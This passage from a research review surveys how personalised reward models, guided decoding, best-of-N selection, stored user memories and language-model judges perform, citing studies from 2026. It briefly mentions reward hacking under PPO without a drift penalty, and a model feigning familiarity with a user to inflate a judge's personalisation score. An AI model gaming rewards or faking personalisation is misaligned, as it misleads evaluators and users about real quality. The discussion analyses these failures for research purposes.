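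One possible explanation is that the rewards barely affected the titles. The shared model, LoRe and a third reward model scored within 0.05 points of one another at every size of language model. Since three such different rewards gave the same small improvement over the language model alone, the improvement may come from the decoding procedure rather than the rewards. Running the same procedure with λ set to zero would test this. If it gave the same titles, then this guidance was too weak to matter, and we still wouldn't know whether an accurate reward could help if used well.

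Some rewards made the titles much worse. VPL averaged 37.6, with a standard deviation of 14 points between training runs, so some runs must have gone badly wrong.

This did not show in the reward models' own scores. Earlier studies of guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the text and to judge it. When Rezk and colleagues did this, the shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. For GenARM, a shared reward model trained to score individual tokens, the figure was 99.8% with the largest language model, although ROUGE-1 had fallen slightly. The personalised models scored their own guided titles higher 48% to 97% of the time. A high figure shows that decoding found text with a high reward, as it was designed to do.

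The best method used no reward model. It put eight examples of the author's earlier preferences into the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, and scored 48.9, compared with 46.0 for the best reward method. Guided decoding did better with smaller language models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the examples did better with 3 billion.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from personalization. Random examples from the same author raised the score by 2.0 points over the language model alone, and choosing similar ones added another 1.5. Titles of similar papers may supply useful technical words, whoever wrote them. A comparison with examples from other authors in the same field would show how much the author's own style contributes.

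Titles are also a narrow test because they are short and depend more on the paper's content than on its author's taste. ROUGE-1 gives a low score to an equally good title that uses different words, and a full score to the author's words in a meaningless order. The study covers language models of at most 7 billion parameters and only one way of using a reward. The researchers left out best-of-N because generating many responses takes too long for everyday use.

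### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N avoids the difficulty of having a reward model score incomplete responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 candidates for each task in nine datasets, where each task came with a reference text written by the user. Picking the candidate with the greatest word overlap with the reference showed how much improvement was possible. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. These reward models had the user's profile in the prompt but had not been trained to use it.

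Some of the possible improvement is luck, because the closest of 64 texts may share words with the reference by chance. Two measures of overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, agreed on the best candidate in only 12–37% of cases. But better choices were clearly possible, since a small ranking model trained on the language model's own candidates kept improving as the number of candidates grew. It also beat the general reward models on BLEU, which it hadn't been trained on. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same candidates did better still. This supports training and testing reward models on the kind of responses they will choose between.

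The same study also used its small ranking model to guide decoding. On average, this worked only as well as picking the best of one to four finished candidates, depending on the task. Guided decoding may therefore understate what a reward model can do.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized RewardBench* that pairwise accuracy can predict response quality if the pairs are well chosen. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the answers that avoided the points scored somewhat lower on all three.

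The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached in one of three subject areas. Like most models in the main test, it had no information about the user, so that figure mainly reflects what people in general want from an answer. When the researchers gave it the user's actual list, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The difficulty is therefore in working out what the user wants, since the model can recognise a suitable answer once it has the list.

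Ma and colleagues then used six shared reward models to improve a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, both by picking the best of 16 responses and by fine-tuning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Another language model judged the responses against each user's list. The table shows each reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark and the average score of the resulting responses, from 0 to 1. Without a reward model, the responses scored 0.14.

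| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With both best-of-N and PPO, the most accurate of the six reward models gave the best responses, but the least accurate came second. The rank correlation between accuracy and response quality (Spearman's, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.45, so none of these figures is reliably above zero. The newer benchmark does better on measures that give more weight to the top of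 the ranking, mainly because it ranks the best model first.

The PPO results also depend on Ma and colleagues' choice to remove the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. Removing it makes reward hacking easier, and may be why training with two of the six reward models made the language model worse.

VRF's best-of-N test compares personalised reward models by the answers they choose. For each question from an unseen PRISM user, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write eight answers in different styles. Each reward model chose one, and GPT-5.1, given a profile of the user, judged that answer against the shared reward model's choice. VRF had the highest win rate, even for users with only three to five reference comparisons.

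The test may favour VRF because the eight styles came from labels for VRF's own basis rewards, so the candidates differed in just the ways VRF had learned to tell apart. The researchers also report each win rate relative to the lowest in the test, so readers can't tell how often VRF's pick beat the shared model's.

These positive results conflict less with the Pref-LaMP findings than they seem to. Lee and colleagues gave the reward models finished answers that differed clearly in style, while guided decoding steered a title word by word. Ma and colleagues used only shared reward models in their best-of-N and PPO tests, and their correlations are too imprecise to rule out a weak relationship. The tests also differ in what counts as a good response, which may be one that resembles the user's own text, covers the user's list or suits a profile, and the users did not see the responses in any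 of them.

### Personalising from conversations

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT let users write standing instructions and can store memories from earlier conversations. They add this information to the prompt as text, so the user doesn't have to compare any responses. But the system may infer something false about the user, apply a true fact where it doesn't belong, or use a relevant fact badly.

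In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step on 550 real conversations from 50 users. In the first step, a language model listed lasting facts about each user, such as their job or preferred format, and three paid annotators judged whether the conversations supported those facts. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic.

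Across the real and synthetic conversations, annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 attributes. In 53.9% of these cases, the model had overgeneralised, for example by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16.1%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. For example, one user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. These mistakes matter more in a stored memory than in a single reply, because they can affect every later conversation.

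Many of the errors were fixable. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and had the language model revise the attributes the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

In the second step, human annotators and language models selected the attributes that should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator selected about 20% of them, while the models selected 40–60%. One model selected someone's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so agreement between models doesn't show that they are right.

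For the last step, five language models wrote responses using only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators compared each response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses as equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating of 3.18 slightly favoured personalisation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, while personalisation made the responses of two open-weight models worse. A complete system would probably do worse because it would also have to choose the attributes.

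The annotators had to imagine what other people would like, based on a list of facts about each person. A user and an annotator might disagree, for example, about whether a reference to the user's work is thoughtful or annoying.

This also did not test a commercial product. Standing instructions avoid some of the errors in the first step because the user writes them, but an assistant can still apply them to the wrong request. The closest evidence from real participants is the PRISM-X result described earlier, in which adding user information to the system prompt made people less likely to choose the model. A company could measure the effect of its memory feature more directly by switching it off for a random sample of conversations and asking those users to rate the responses.

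### Can a language model judge for the user?

Zhang and colleagues gave the same comparisons to five language models. All of them rated personalisation higher than people did.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

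The low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33 on average. The ratings of a fourth person who agreed with them to the same extent would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best language models' correlations aren't far below that. Their inflated ratings are a more serious problem for anyone using these models to decide whether personalisation helps at all.

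One cause is that some judges reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as their interest in machine learning. Such mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings. In *APM* (2026), a judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%, to 8.9 out of 10, when the researchers told a language model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. Researchers often randomise the order of the responses and match their length in such tests, as in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). These steps control for two other known biases, but not for the bias towards responses that only appear personalised.

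Other studies report much better agreement between language models and people. For phone tasks with explicit criteria, Ning and colleagues found that a language-model judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the criteria. Ma and colleagues gave their judge each user's list of requirements, and it favoured the same answer as people in 97.5% of pairs. In both cases, the judge only had to check whether a response met requirements that someone had already written down.

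Agreement can be high without such a list. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students compared responses for users described in a profile. A language model matched their majority choice 90% of the time, but the students and the model were guessing from the same profile. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that outsiders may not agree with each other. Two people picked the same response 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on prompts adapted to a particular user, though the second figure comes from a very small sample. Annotators reported that they had to keep track of more requirements and take the view of someone whose preferences they might not share.

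### Asking the users themselves

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared language-model judges with the people a system was meant to serve. Their tool, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from papers the researcher selects, proposes ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. The tool did well in tests with synthetic users and language-model judges. The team then held 90-minute interviews with 21 people who used it for their own questions.

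The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, proposals and reports. They also found nine kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles overstated what the person knew, and some proposals drifted from the question. Balepur and colleagues also had language models predict each participant's satisfaction, but the predictions were never more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

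People might have been just as satisfied with a generic report, so high satisfaction doesn't show that personalisation caused it. In a smaller pilot study, all five computer science students preferred the personalised report to the generic one. They could first edit their profiles and choose among the proposals, so part of the benefit may have come from telling the system what they wanted.

Few researchers test personalisation with real users. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used language-model judges, and two included studies with real users.
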